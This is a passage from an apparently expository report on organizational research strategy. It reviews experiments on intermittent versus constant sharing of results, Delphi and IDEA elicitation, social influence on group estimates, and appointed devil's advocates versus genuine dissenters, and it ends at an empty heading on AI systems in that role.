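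Delaying reports of inconclusive failures doesn't work if the laboratory announces successes immediately, because teams will then interpret silence as failure. The laboratory would have to release partial successes and inconclusive failures together, on a date fixed in advance. The date could be earlier if several teams are about to abandon the problem and one of them has evidence that it can be solved.

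Hiding a complete solution, by contrast, maintains the other teams' effort only if the manager lets them continue after the problem has been solved. In the two-team example, there is a 24% chance that one team works through the second period for nothing. The extra work may be worthwhile if a second, independent solution is useful as a check. Otherwise the laboratory should announce the solution and move people to other work, even though teams will then learn something when no solution is announced.

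### Salaried researchers under one manager

An employer can order someone to test the neglected approach, which removes the problem the focus-group scheme was designed to solve. Selective disclosure matters mainly where researchers choose their own directions or a manager can't tell careful work from half-hearted work. Immorlica and colleagues also assume that each agent acts only once, and they list agents with long-term goals as an open problem. But researchers stay for years, remember what they have seen, and may wait for another team to do the exploring.

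Salaried researchers usually compete for credit and promotion rather than a cash prize, and much of this goes to whoever gets a result first. A laboratory that delays results but still rewards only the first team has chosen the worst of the four combinations in the table. To benefit from hiding successes, it would have to give comparable credit to every team that succeeds before the release date. Halac and colleagues suggest an arrangement of this kind, in which an organization makes two employees jointly responsible for two tasks of unknown difficulty, splits the reward when both succeed at a task, and reports no progress until a deadline.

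In the models of hidden contests, teams learn about each other only from the principal's announcements. In a real organization, employees also notice which team gets new staff or more computing power, so a manager who holds back a result but acts on it immediately has effectively disclosed it. All of these schemes therefore require the manager to delay some decisions as well as some announcements. The models also assume that the principal will keep to the announced rule.

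A single employer has an advantage over rival firms in dealing with dead ends because it benefits when any of its teams avoids repeating a failure. It can therefore reward failure reports itself, without a third party collecting money from competitors. Some reward is still necessary, because a team that reports a dead end may lose its budget to the team it has just helped. The employer could reduce the incentive to hide dead ends by counting well-documented negative results toward promotion and guaranteeing that the team keeps its staff for its next project.

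## Experiments on intermittent contact and delayed disclosure

The models depend on assumptions about how people respond to each other's results. Two experiments tested those responses by changing when people could see each other's work. One gave groups of three a short puzzle, and the other gave several hundred programmers a real genomics problem for two weeks. Their results conflict on whether withholding work improves a group's best answer.

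### The traveling salesperson experiment

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) used the traveling salesperson problem, in which people look for the shortest route that visits every city on a map, in this case 25, and returns to the start. Changing one leg of a route always forces a change elsewhere, and many mediocre routes can't be improved by small adjustments. The puzzle therefore resembles research problems whose parts depend on each other.

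The experiment had 309 subjects, according to Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*. They worked at computers in anonymous groups of three. Each map had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds, about 14 minutes in all. Each person drew a route in every round and could see its length in the next. Anyone who found the shortest route earned 50 cents for that round, whatever the other two did.

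People in constant contact saw the other members' latest routes in every round. Those in intermittent contact saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and those without contact never saw them. The last row of the table comes from a second set of trials, in which the computer also stored each person's best route.

| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
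| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Average quality of all routes | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Groups that found the shortest route, with storage | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

The small difference between intermittent contact and no contact in how often groups found the shortest route could easily be chance. Intermittent contact was clearly better than no contact only in average quality, where it matched constant contact. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, by 15 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant once Bernstein and colleagues controlled for the map and people's ability, but its size is uncertain. If the 514 trials they analyzed were split equally among the six conditions, the margin of error is nearly 15 points. Comparing each group's best route, whether or not it was the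 shortest possible, gives firmer evidence that constant contact did worse.

The largest improvements came in the intermittent groups during rounds when members could see each other's routes. Members who were behind could copy a better route, but the person with the best route also improved most in these rounds. A worse route often contains correct legs that the best one lacks, and after the members had worked apart, their routes differed enough for the leader to find some of these legs. Under constant contact, the routes had already become too similar.

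In Zollman's model, separation helps because someone keeps testing a method that looks bad. In this experiment, separation also made the later exchange more useful because people had more to borrow from each other. If a laboratory ended a closed period by releasing only a ranking of its teams, it would lose this second benefit, because the leading team would learn nothing from lower-scoring work.

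### What stored solutions did

The storage feature reminded people of their own best route so far and let them reload it with one click. With it, people tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, depending on the condition. Average quality rose in all three conditions, but the intermittent groups lost their advantage in finding the shortest route.

Bernstein and colleagues traced this to how people behaved when close to a solution, meaning that they had 22 or 23 correct legs and nobody in the group had found the shortest route. In intermittent groups without storage, people were this close in 10.6% of rounds and improved from there 8.9% of the time. With storage, they were close more often, in 17.8% of rounds, but improved only 2.2% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives an improvement on a nearly correct route in about 0.9% of all rounds without storage and 0.4% with it.

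Research teams need stored code and results. The experiment stored only each person's own routes, so it did not test a shared repository. But a repository that always shows everyone the best current version combines storage with constant contact, and the groups in the experiment that had both tried the fewest different routes. Hiding teams' code from each other may achieve little if each team starts every new attempt from its own best version. A laboratory could keep its archives but require some attempts during a closed period to start from scratch or from an older version.

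### Open and closed code in a programming contest

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran an experiment on TopCoder, a website for programming contests. The 733 people who signed up had two weeks to write an algorithm for annotating genetic sequences, a problem from researchers at Harvard Medical School. An automatic test scored every submission for speed and accuracy. Boudreau and Lakhani divided people of similar skill at random among three groups of about 244. One group could see all submitted code immediately, another could see none until the end, and a third worked with closed code for the first week and open code for the second.

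| | Closed until the end | Closed, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

With open code, fewer people took part and they worked less, reporting an average of 10.0 hours compared with 14.1 in the closed group. Of the 33 people who submitted in the open group, 30 looked at other people's code, and they opened about 34 submissions each.

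Three experts classified each submission's approach by which of ten basic techniques it used. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but it also made 69% fewer submissions, so it tried more than twice as many approaches per submission. Much of the lost variety may therefore come from lower effort, as Boudreau and Lakhani partly concede. The open group's submissions were also concentrated on fewer approaches, which is better evidence of convergence. All of them used approaches with above-median potential, judged by the best score anyone in the experiment achieved with each.

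This convergence did no visible harm, since the open group got the best score with the least work. In the puzzle, by contrast, the best answers found under constant contact were worse than those found under the other conditions. One likely reason for the difference is that a fast algorithm combines many separate tricks, and a programmer who can read everyone's code doesn't have to invent them all. Contestants in the closed group could see everyone's scores, so they knew who was ahead but not why. The open group also seems to have converged on good approaches. If the early leader had used a technique that couldn't be improved much, the same behavior could have left the whole group with a mediocre algorithm.

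Two features of the design make the comparison less certain. Each rule was tested on only one group, so a single exceptional programmer could have decided which group got the best score. The prizes were also split differently. In the closed group, all the money went to the five best final entries each week, while in the open group half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. The smaller prizes for winning may have reduced effort in the open group, regardless of the chance to copy. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness generally gives better solutions, and consider the trade-off between effort and reuse the more general finding.

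The group that switched from closed to open code most closely resembles delayed result sharing. It had nearly as much participation and variety as the closed group, and the highest median score of the three. But its best score fell between those of the other two groups, so full openness would have been the better choice here for an organization that cared only about the best algorithm.

### Replications and newer experiments

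Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the puzzle experiment. *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019) reports a larger study, with 1,620 subjects, but that study varied who was connected to whom rather than when people had contact.

Research on brainstorming offers some indirect support. Utley's *Alternate Solo & Team* cites three experiments by Korde and Paulus in which alternating individual and group sessions produced the most ideas. Knowledge at Wharton's *How group dynamics may be killing innovation* describes an experiment with students in which working alone and then together produced better ideas on average than teamwork throughout. However, the number of ideas is a poor measure of their quality. *How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?* reports that the number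 of solutions people generated did not consistently predict how well they did. In that experiment, collaborating groups did better than separate solvers on simple problems but worse on complex ones.

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, tested how early information about one project affects a group's exploration. In their preregistered online experiment from December 2024, groups chose among five projects of unknown value in two periods. Everyone learned the value of all the projects tried in the first period before choosing again, and people who chose the same project each received its full value. Some groups also knew the value of one project from the start. Revealing a medium-value project lowered the group's total earnings by 5% and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Revealing a poor project had no significant effect,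 and revealing an excellent one helped.

In the underlying model, accurate information can do harm. Suppose there are five projects, each with a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 50 and a 20% chance of being worth 100. If nobody knows what any project is worth and there are at least five people, they spread out over all five. Each can expect 30 in the first period and about 80 in the second, when everyone can choose the best project found. Now suppose everyone knows at the start that one project is worth 50. Trying another is worth 30 on average, plus a 20% chance of earning 50 more in the second period, for a total of 40, which is less than the 50 from the known project. Everyone therefore chooses the known project, earns 100 over the two periods instead of about 110, and never finds a project worth 100.

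The earlier ulcer biopsy example involved a misleading failure. In this experiment, an accurate report of a moderate success ends the search, which suggests a laboratory may need to delay such reports too. A manager might not notice the loss, because average earnings fell far less than the chance of finding the best project.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of research on the genetics of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a promising but inferior gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough afterwards was 16 percentage points less likely than if early work had found only weak candidates. To test whether the early finding caused this difference, they used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and so tend to attract research earlier. The evidence comes from decades of real research, but the causal conclusion depends on the assumption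 that mouse genetics affected breakthroughs only through this early research.

Competition weakened the effect in both the experiment and the disease records. Group rewards may work in the opposite direction, since *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups* reports that people searching for rewards relied less on each other's finds when they were paid as a group. Neither result shows which reward scheme would work best for salaried teams.

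People may also respond differently to each other's effort than to each other's results. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, had pairs decide how much effort to put into a project that might be worthless. In theory, seeing a partner work hard without success should discourage people, and those who anticipate this should work less from the start. In her experiment, people worked more when their partner could see their effort, apparently because they were setting an example and establishing a norm. A laboratory could therefore tell isolated teams how much work the others are doing without revealing what those teams have found.

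Besides setting a schedule, a laboratory has to decide what people should share when the closed period ends. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to design sharing rules for ten simulated agents that combined elements to discover new ones. The best rules took account of what each agent already knew and produced up to 37% more discoveries than standard arrangements. This advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the timing and recipients the same but chose the shared content at random. These were simulations of a game, but they suggest that a laboratory should choose carefully which results each team receives.

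### From short tasks to long research projects

People received exact scores in the puzzle, the contest and the five-project game, so these experiments test the copying in the simulations by Fang and colleagues more than the misleading results in Zollman's model. In research that lasts months, an encouraging result may fail a larger test, and teams can disagree about how to measure success. Exchanging results could then spread errors as well as good ideas, and keeping teams apart longer might let them discover more of those errors.

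A person in the puzzle could also abandon a route and try a new one within 50 seconds. A research team may need months to build the tools for a different approach, so it might not switch immediately after seeing a better result elsewhere. Once it has switched, though, going back is hard. It isn't clear whether the slower copying or the difficulty of reversing it has the larger effect.

The right interval between exchanges is probably easier to judge by counting attempts than by counting days. People in the intermittent groups saw each other's routes every third round. By analogy, a team that completes one major experiment a month would exchange results about every three months. This is only a starting point, because Bernstein and colleagues tested only one interval and listed the best frequency as an open question.

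The subjects in the puzzle experiment were strangers, with no bosses present. Jesse Shore, one of the experiment's authors, told Boston University that he would expect an even stronger case for intermittent contact in face-to-face meetings, where people defer to friends and superiors, though this is conjecture. Colleagues are also harder to keep apart than strangers at separate computers, and employees may resent being kept from work that could help them. Shore called the task very stylized, noting that people could easily copy the good parts of an otherwise poor route. They would have less to borrow from each other where the parts of an approach work only together, as in some of the simulations by Fang and colleagues.

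### A trial inside a laboratory

A laboratory could test these rules by randomly assigning its research problems to different sharing schedules. All teams on one problem would follow the same schedule, because a team with full access would otherwise pass results to one without it. One set of problems would have continuous sharing, another an exchange after every few experiments, and another a single release at the end. A fourth could have contact that gradually becomes denser. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of network research on people and AI agents, associates that pattern with early exploration and later exploitation.

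Credit, budgets and starting approaches should be the same under every schedule, so that the trial does not mix the effects of prizes and disclosure, as the programming contest did. The laboratory could then separately vary whether teams see each other's scores, code or both, and whether they may start each attempt from their best stored version. Managers should not reallocate staff or computing power before the trial ends, or it will measure the managers' reactions to early results rather than the teams'.

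A laboratory would need about 170 problems under each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 33% and 48% in the puzzle, at the usual 5% significance threshold. No laboratory has that many major projects, so an experiment would have to use smaller problems lasting days or weeks, and measure the quality of solutions on a continuous scale instead of counting successes. The results would then apply most directly to small problems.

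For each problem, the laboratory should record the best and average results on a final test that the teams have not seen. It should also record staff hours and computing power, since a schedule could produce better answers by making people work longer. Outside experts who don't know the schedule could classify the teams' approaches, as the experts in the programming contest did, and track how quickly the approaches became alike. Just before each exchange, teams could guess what the others had found, and unusually accurate guesses would reveal leaks.

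To measure premature convergence directly, the laboratory would have to follow up on approaches that teams abandoned. It could select some at random, give each a fixed budget and a new team, and count how many match or beat the approaches that replaced them. If a schedule protects good ideas, fewer of the approaches abandoned under it should succeed on the second attempt.

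## Experiments on collecting independent judgments before discussion

The puzzle and the programming contest varied when people could see each other's solutions. An organization can also control when people learn each other's opinions. If a director asks people at a planning meeting which of eight proposals looks best, the first speaker influences everyone else, and the director can't tell how many would have reached the same view alone. Several procedures avoid this by having everyone record a judgment before discussion starts.

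### How the procedures work

Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with questionnaires:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers privately.
2. The facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, such as the average, without names.
3. Each expert privately revises their answer or keeps it. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat.
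4. The facilitator combines the final answers, usually giving each expert equal weight.

For Delphi panels, Rowe (2001) recommends 5 to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge, two or three rounds, and feedback that includes each expert's reasons as well as the average. Delphi is slow, and OTexts' *The Delphi method* warns that a panel may lose interest if agreement takes too long.

In the nominal group technique, people in one room generate options as well as judge them. Members first write down ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, and the facilitator lists each idea without debate until nobody has more to add. The group discusses the list to clarify it, and everyone votes privately.

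In estimate-talk-estimate, people write down a private estimate, discuss the question openly and then privately write a second estimate. The facilitator averages the second estimates. The estimates can stay anonymous, but everyone knows who made which argument.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines Delphi with estimate-talk-estimate. In the version that *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes, experts research a question and privately give a best estimate with lower and upper bounds. They then see the group's estimates, discuss them and privately revise their own, and the facilitator combines the results mathematically. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces the protocol to people who run trials for rare diseases. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score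 emerging research issues, keeping scores anonymous in both rounds and not seeking consensus. It also reports that IDEA has done well in early comparisons with prediction markets.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

Suppose several reviewers estimate how many weeks a project will take. Each estimate is typically off by 20 weeks in either direction, independently of the others. In the right-hand column of the table, the reviewers have also all read the same optimistic report, which lowers every estimate by 10 weeks. Averaging n estimates reduces the independent error to about 20/√n weeks, because the individual errors partly cancel, but leaves the shared 10-week error unchanged. The typical error of the average in that column is therefore √(10² + 20²/n) weeks.

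| Reviewers | Typical error of the average, no shared error | With a shared error of 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 weeks | 22.4 weeks |
| 4 | 10 weeks | 14.1 weeks |
| 16 | 5 weeks | 11.2 weeks |
| 100 | 2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If 8 of the 16 reviewers had used other evidence and avoided the shared error, the typical error would be about 7 weeks, which is smaller than with 100 reviewers who all read the report. Private estimates stop a meeting from creating a new shared error, but they don't remove one that reviewers already had. An organization that wants accurate estimates therefore has to choose reviewers with different sources of information and keep their first answers separate.

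### Early comparisons

RAND tested Delphi in 1968 on students who answered almanac questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate. Rowe and Wright reviewed Delphi experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than the averaged judgments of people who never interacted. They did worse in 2 and tied in 2. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in 5 studies, worse in 1, and tied in 2. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

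These counts show how often Delphi did better, but not by how much. The studies also tested different versions of Delphi. Rowe (1996) objects that if one version beats discussion and another doesn't, the label "Delphi" does little to explain why.

Delphi did less well in an experiment by Gustafson and colleagues (1973). Small groups that talked between estimates were more accurate than individuals, but written feedback alone did not improve accuracy. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that the individuals answered once but the groups answered several times. The groups may have improved just by thinking about the question again. He also suggests that the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from written feedback.

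### Does seeing other people's estimates help?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment without conversation. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each answer close to the truth. Between answers, students saw either nothing, the group's average, or everybody's estimates. Each group answered two questions under each of these three conditions.

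When students could see other people's estimates, the range of estimates narrowed sharply, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up about one place further from the middle of the ranked estimates. Students still became more confident. An outsider consulting such a group would have found it close to unanimous and could not have known that the agreement came from copying.

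Lorenz and colleagues analyze this with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

*squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates*

Suppose the true answer is 10 and three people guess 6, 9 and 18. Their average is 11, so its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors average 27, and the variance of the guesses is 26. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise them to 10.5, 11 and 11.5. The individual squared errors now average about 1.2, and the variance is about 0.2. The people who guessed 6 and 18 are much closer to the truth, and the one who guessed 9 is still off by 1. But the average is still 11, so the group's answer is no better, and the truth now lies outside the range of the estimates.

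In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that social influence could make a group's average estimate more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. The 1,040 people placed in networks of 40 gave a private estimate, then revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were linked to. The other 320 revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. In 13 of the networks everyone had the same number of links, and in the other 13 one central member had far more than the rest.

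In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% from the first round to the last, the average individual error by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. Becker attributes the improvement in the group's average to people who started close to the truth and changed their estimates less, so that the others moved toward them. Groups in which this pattern was stronger improved more. In the networks with a central member, the group improved if that person's first estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth, and otherwise got worse.

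Both experiments found that influence reduces the range of opinions, and their results differ only on whether it makes the average more accurate. The layout of the networks probably doesn't explain this difference, because Lorenz and colleagues gave nobody a privileged position either. Their experiment was much smaller, and Becker calculates that it could easily have missed an improvement of the size he found. The two teams also measured accuracy differently. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean because some students guessed answers many times too large, and it gives such guesses less weight. Becker, Brackbill and Centola used the ordinary average and the median.

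A later experiment casts doubt on whether the improvement is dependable. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, randomly assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20 that either exchanged numbers, as in Delphi, or talked in a chat room for three minutes. Each format had 100 groups, spread over ten questions. The average became more accurate in 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers and 54% of those that talked, and neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. Exchanging numbers helped when the more accurate people changed their estimates less, as in 2017, but they did not always do so. In a laboratory, the reviewers who change their estimates least may be experts on the current method, who could judge its prospects correctly but misjudge those of rival methods.

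### When discussion helps

In the same experiment, the effect of discussion depended on whether most members' first estimates were on the same side of the group average as the truth. For example, if the first estimates averaged 50 and the truth was 60, discussion was likely to help when most members started above 50 and to hurt when most started below it. Discussion improved the average in 69% of groups where most members started on the same side as the truth, and in 40% of groups where most started on the opposite side. In groups that exchanged only numbers, the side most members started on made little difference.

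Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát attribute this to people's unequal influence in conversation. Groups were more likely to improve if the most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group average as the true answer, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. The group's result therefore depended largely on who happened to talk most. The participants were anonymous strangers, and the effect could well be stronger where the most talkative person is also the boss. Discussion can also fail to bring out facts that only one member knows, a problem known as hidden profiles.

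A manager can't apply this rule in advance, because it requires knowing the answer. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, propose using the distribution of first estimates, which a manager can observe. They reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups did better with influence concentrated in a few members when a few first estimates were far higher than the rest, and with equal influence when the estimates were roughly symmetric. A few extreme guesses can distort a simple average, but a single influential member is unlikely to have made one of them.

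Using the median is a simpler remedy for wild guesses. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density had a mean of 2,644 people per square kilometer and a median of 130, while the true figure was 184. Some of the benefit of concentrated influence on such questions may come from correcting errors that using the median instead of the mean would have avoided.

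This evidence doesn't settle whether group members should talk after recording their estimates. Recording them first is worthwhile either way, because it takes only a few minutes and preserves evidence of how much people disagreed before they heard each other.

### Scoring research proposals

A laboratory can use these procedures to judge its own plans. Before a planning meeting, each reviewer, including the director, would privately score every proposal and give reasons. A facilitator would circulate the scores and reasons without names. The meeting would focus on the proposals reviewers disagreed about most, and everyone would then score again in private. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends using IDEA in a similar way to judge papers, and cites evidence that the protocol has helped experts predict which research findings will replicate.

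This procedure protects the independence of people's judgments and makes it safer to disagree with the director, though in a small laboratory colleagues may recognize each other's reasoning. It does not ensure that the laboratory funds different approaches. If the facilitator averages the scores into one ranking and the director funds proposals in rank order, the procedure can reduce exploratory diversity. A proposal that four reviewers each score 7 out of 10 ranks above one that gets 9, 9, 3 and 3, so moderately popular projects are funded ahead of those with a few strong supporters.

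The averages may still be the best available estimates of each proposal's merit. But funding the proposals with the highest scores can produce a poor set of projects, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose a laboratory can fund three of five proposals. Three are versions of the main approach and rest on the same premise, so they all succeed or all fail, with a 40% chance of success. The other two use different approaches, and each has an independent 25% chance of success.

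| Projects funded | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The three highest-scoring | 40% | 1.2 |
| One version of the main approach and both alternatives | 66% | 0.9 |

The laboratory should fund the varied set if it needs one working solution, but fund by rank if every success has separate value. Funding by rank would also be better if the three versions of the main approach could fail independently, because the chance of at least one success would then be 78%. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time never have to consider whether projects would fail together, so the laboratory could also ask them which other projects would probably fail if the one they are scoring did.

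Becker draws a related distinction between estimating and problem solving. Two wrong estimates can average out to a right one if one is too high and the other too low. Poor solutions to a problem can't be averaged into a good one, but having more people search helps because each additional attempt may find the best solution.

A laboratory can therefore average reviewers' estimates of costs and chances of success without choosing projects by those averages alone. It could first group proposals by the premise they depend on, then use the scores to choose the best in each group. It could also reserve some places for proposals that a minority of reviewers strongly support. It should identify these from the scores given before the meeting, because after a discussion the proposal that began with 9, 9, 3 and 3 may have four scores of 6. In the equal networks of the 2017 experiment, people's estimates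 moved much closer together even though they never spoke.

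## Experiments on appointed devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

A director can see from private first scores who disagrees with the favored plan. The director can then bring those people into the decision, or keep the group as it is and appoint a member as a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Appointing a devil's advocate is easier because nobody has to actually disagree. Some experiments have compared devil's advocates with genuine dissenters, and others have compared them with having no critic at all.

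### The same arguments from two kinds of critic

People who believe what they are saying may argue better than people playing a role. To rule this out, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her students gave both kinds of critic the same script. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Everyone initially favored a low award. The messages each person saw from the other three were preprogrammed. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award as a genuine opinion, or made exactly the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

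Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers classified each thought as original or borrowed and noted which side it favored. People who had faced a genuine dissenter generally had the most original thoughts and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their initial view than those who had faced a genuine dissenter. Nemeth interprets this as people convincing themselves that they had been right.

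Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a different version of the devil's advocate role would work better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same objections in every group. In some groups the accomplice was a genuine dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to match the majority's, or known to match the objections. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than those in any other group. The three versions of the devil's advocate role did not differ significantly.

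The most informative case is the devil's advocate who believed her own objections. Everyone knew that she believed them, and she used the same words as the genuine dissenter, but the benefit disappeared because the experimenter had asked her to play the role. Nemeth suggests that people see little point in persuading someone who is playing a part. A director who finds a real skeptic should therefore probably give that person a seat and time to speak, without the title of devil's advocate.

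Both experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not whether they reached a correct decision. A scripted critic can't answer questions or adapt an argument, as a good devil's advocate would in a real meeting. Nemeth's account omits the number of participants and the size of the differences, so the similar results for the three versions of the role could mean that the versions are equivalent or that there were too few groups to tell them apart.

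### Searching for evidence and leaving a losing course

Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A research group that favors one method might mostly run tests it expects the method to pass. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied this bias with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favored the same option, and in others they were split two to one. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate.

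Initial disagreement did more to prevent a one-sided search than the devil's advocate did. Confidence explained much of the effect, presumably because a group that is sure of its choice sees little reason to look for evidence against it. The participants worked in companies and public organizations, which makes the result more relevant to a laboratory than a result from students would be. But the 201 participants formed only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations, so the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

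Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarizing their research on groups of two to seven people, report that devil's advocacy did reduce the bias, though by less than genuine dissent.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied why groups continue or increase their investment in something that is losing. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups whose members had disagreed from the start and which also appointed a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier to keep raising an objection that someone already held. This result is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's finding that the title of devil's advocate removed the benefit of a sincere objection, but the two experiments measured different things. A procedure could make people more willing to change course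 without making their thinking more original.

A devil's advocate is safer when arguing against the laboratory's main approach than against an exploratory one. An exploratory approach with poor early results looks just like a losing investment, and a devil's advocate who argues for ending it could cause the premature convergence that the laboratory wants to avoid.

### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favor a wrong answer, and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among individual members. Suppose everyone in a laboratory has seen the main approach's impressive test scores, while three engineers have each noticed a different flaw. Each engineer may reasonably think their one flaw doesn't matter much. The group will see that the approach is unsound only if all three speak up.

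Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the experimental version in 1985. In their study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was split among members. Groups spend more time on shared facts, partly because more people can mention them. Members also mention and repeat facts that support their own preference more often than facts that contradict it. Sometimes a group just compares preferences and votes.

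Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) used this design in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* to test whether disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong. They analyzed 135 groups of three students, each group choosing one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The researchers distributed each candidate's ten attributes as follows:

| | Best candidate | Each of the other three |
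|---|---|---|
| All the information in the group | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
| What each member saw | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |

Every member saw the same four strengths of each inferior candidate, but each saw a different two of the six weaknesses. In a pretest, 87% of people who had all the information chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who had one member's share. The researchers asked participants for their preferences before discussion and used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. In the discussion, members had to rely on memory and reach a unanimous decision.

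| Preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favored the same inferior candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favored the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favored the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

The second row shows that a dissenter can help a group without being right. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. They also brought up more facts about the candidate nobody had favored. One of the groups that agreed from the start mentioned no facts before deciding. It made little difference whether the members were split two to one or each favored a different candidate.

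The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant. The jump to 62% is much clearer, but the researchers could not randomly assign who favored the best candidate. People who preferred that candidate on the same limited evidence may have been better judges or more persuasive. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in 1985, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that members' actual preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of those 57 groups.

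### Experiments in which devil's advocacy improved decisions

A larger body of research supports the appointed critic. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared groups that worked on a business case in one of three ways. Some had a devil's advocate, some used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative plan, and some received expert advice that nobody challenged. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than the other groups. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments as evidence that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions.

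These results are compatible with most of Nemeth's because she compared an appointed critic with a genuine one, while this research mainly compares an appointed critic with no critic. An organization whose staff all agree can only choose between an appointed critic and none, at least in the short run.

Devil's advocacy also structures the discussion, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, and this structure, rather than the critic's dissent, may be what improves the decision. It makes a group spend time on a plan's weaknesses before adopting it, which a fixed agenda item might do equally well. An experiment could test this by giving some groups the same schedule and time for criticism without appointing a devil's advocate.

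Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy in groups whose members had different information. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which the researchers warn could make decisions harder to carry out. The researchers recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticizing each other's ideas constructively.

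They also expect the benefit to shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer, and the pilot experiment suggests why. If all three members favor the same inferior candidate, a devil's advocate among them knows only two of that candidate's six weaknesses. The other four come out only if the advocate's objections lead colleagues to mention facts against their own choice.

### AI systems in the role

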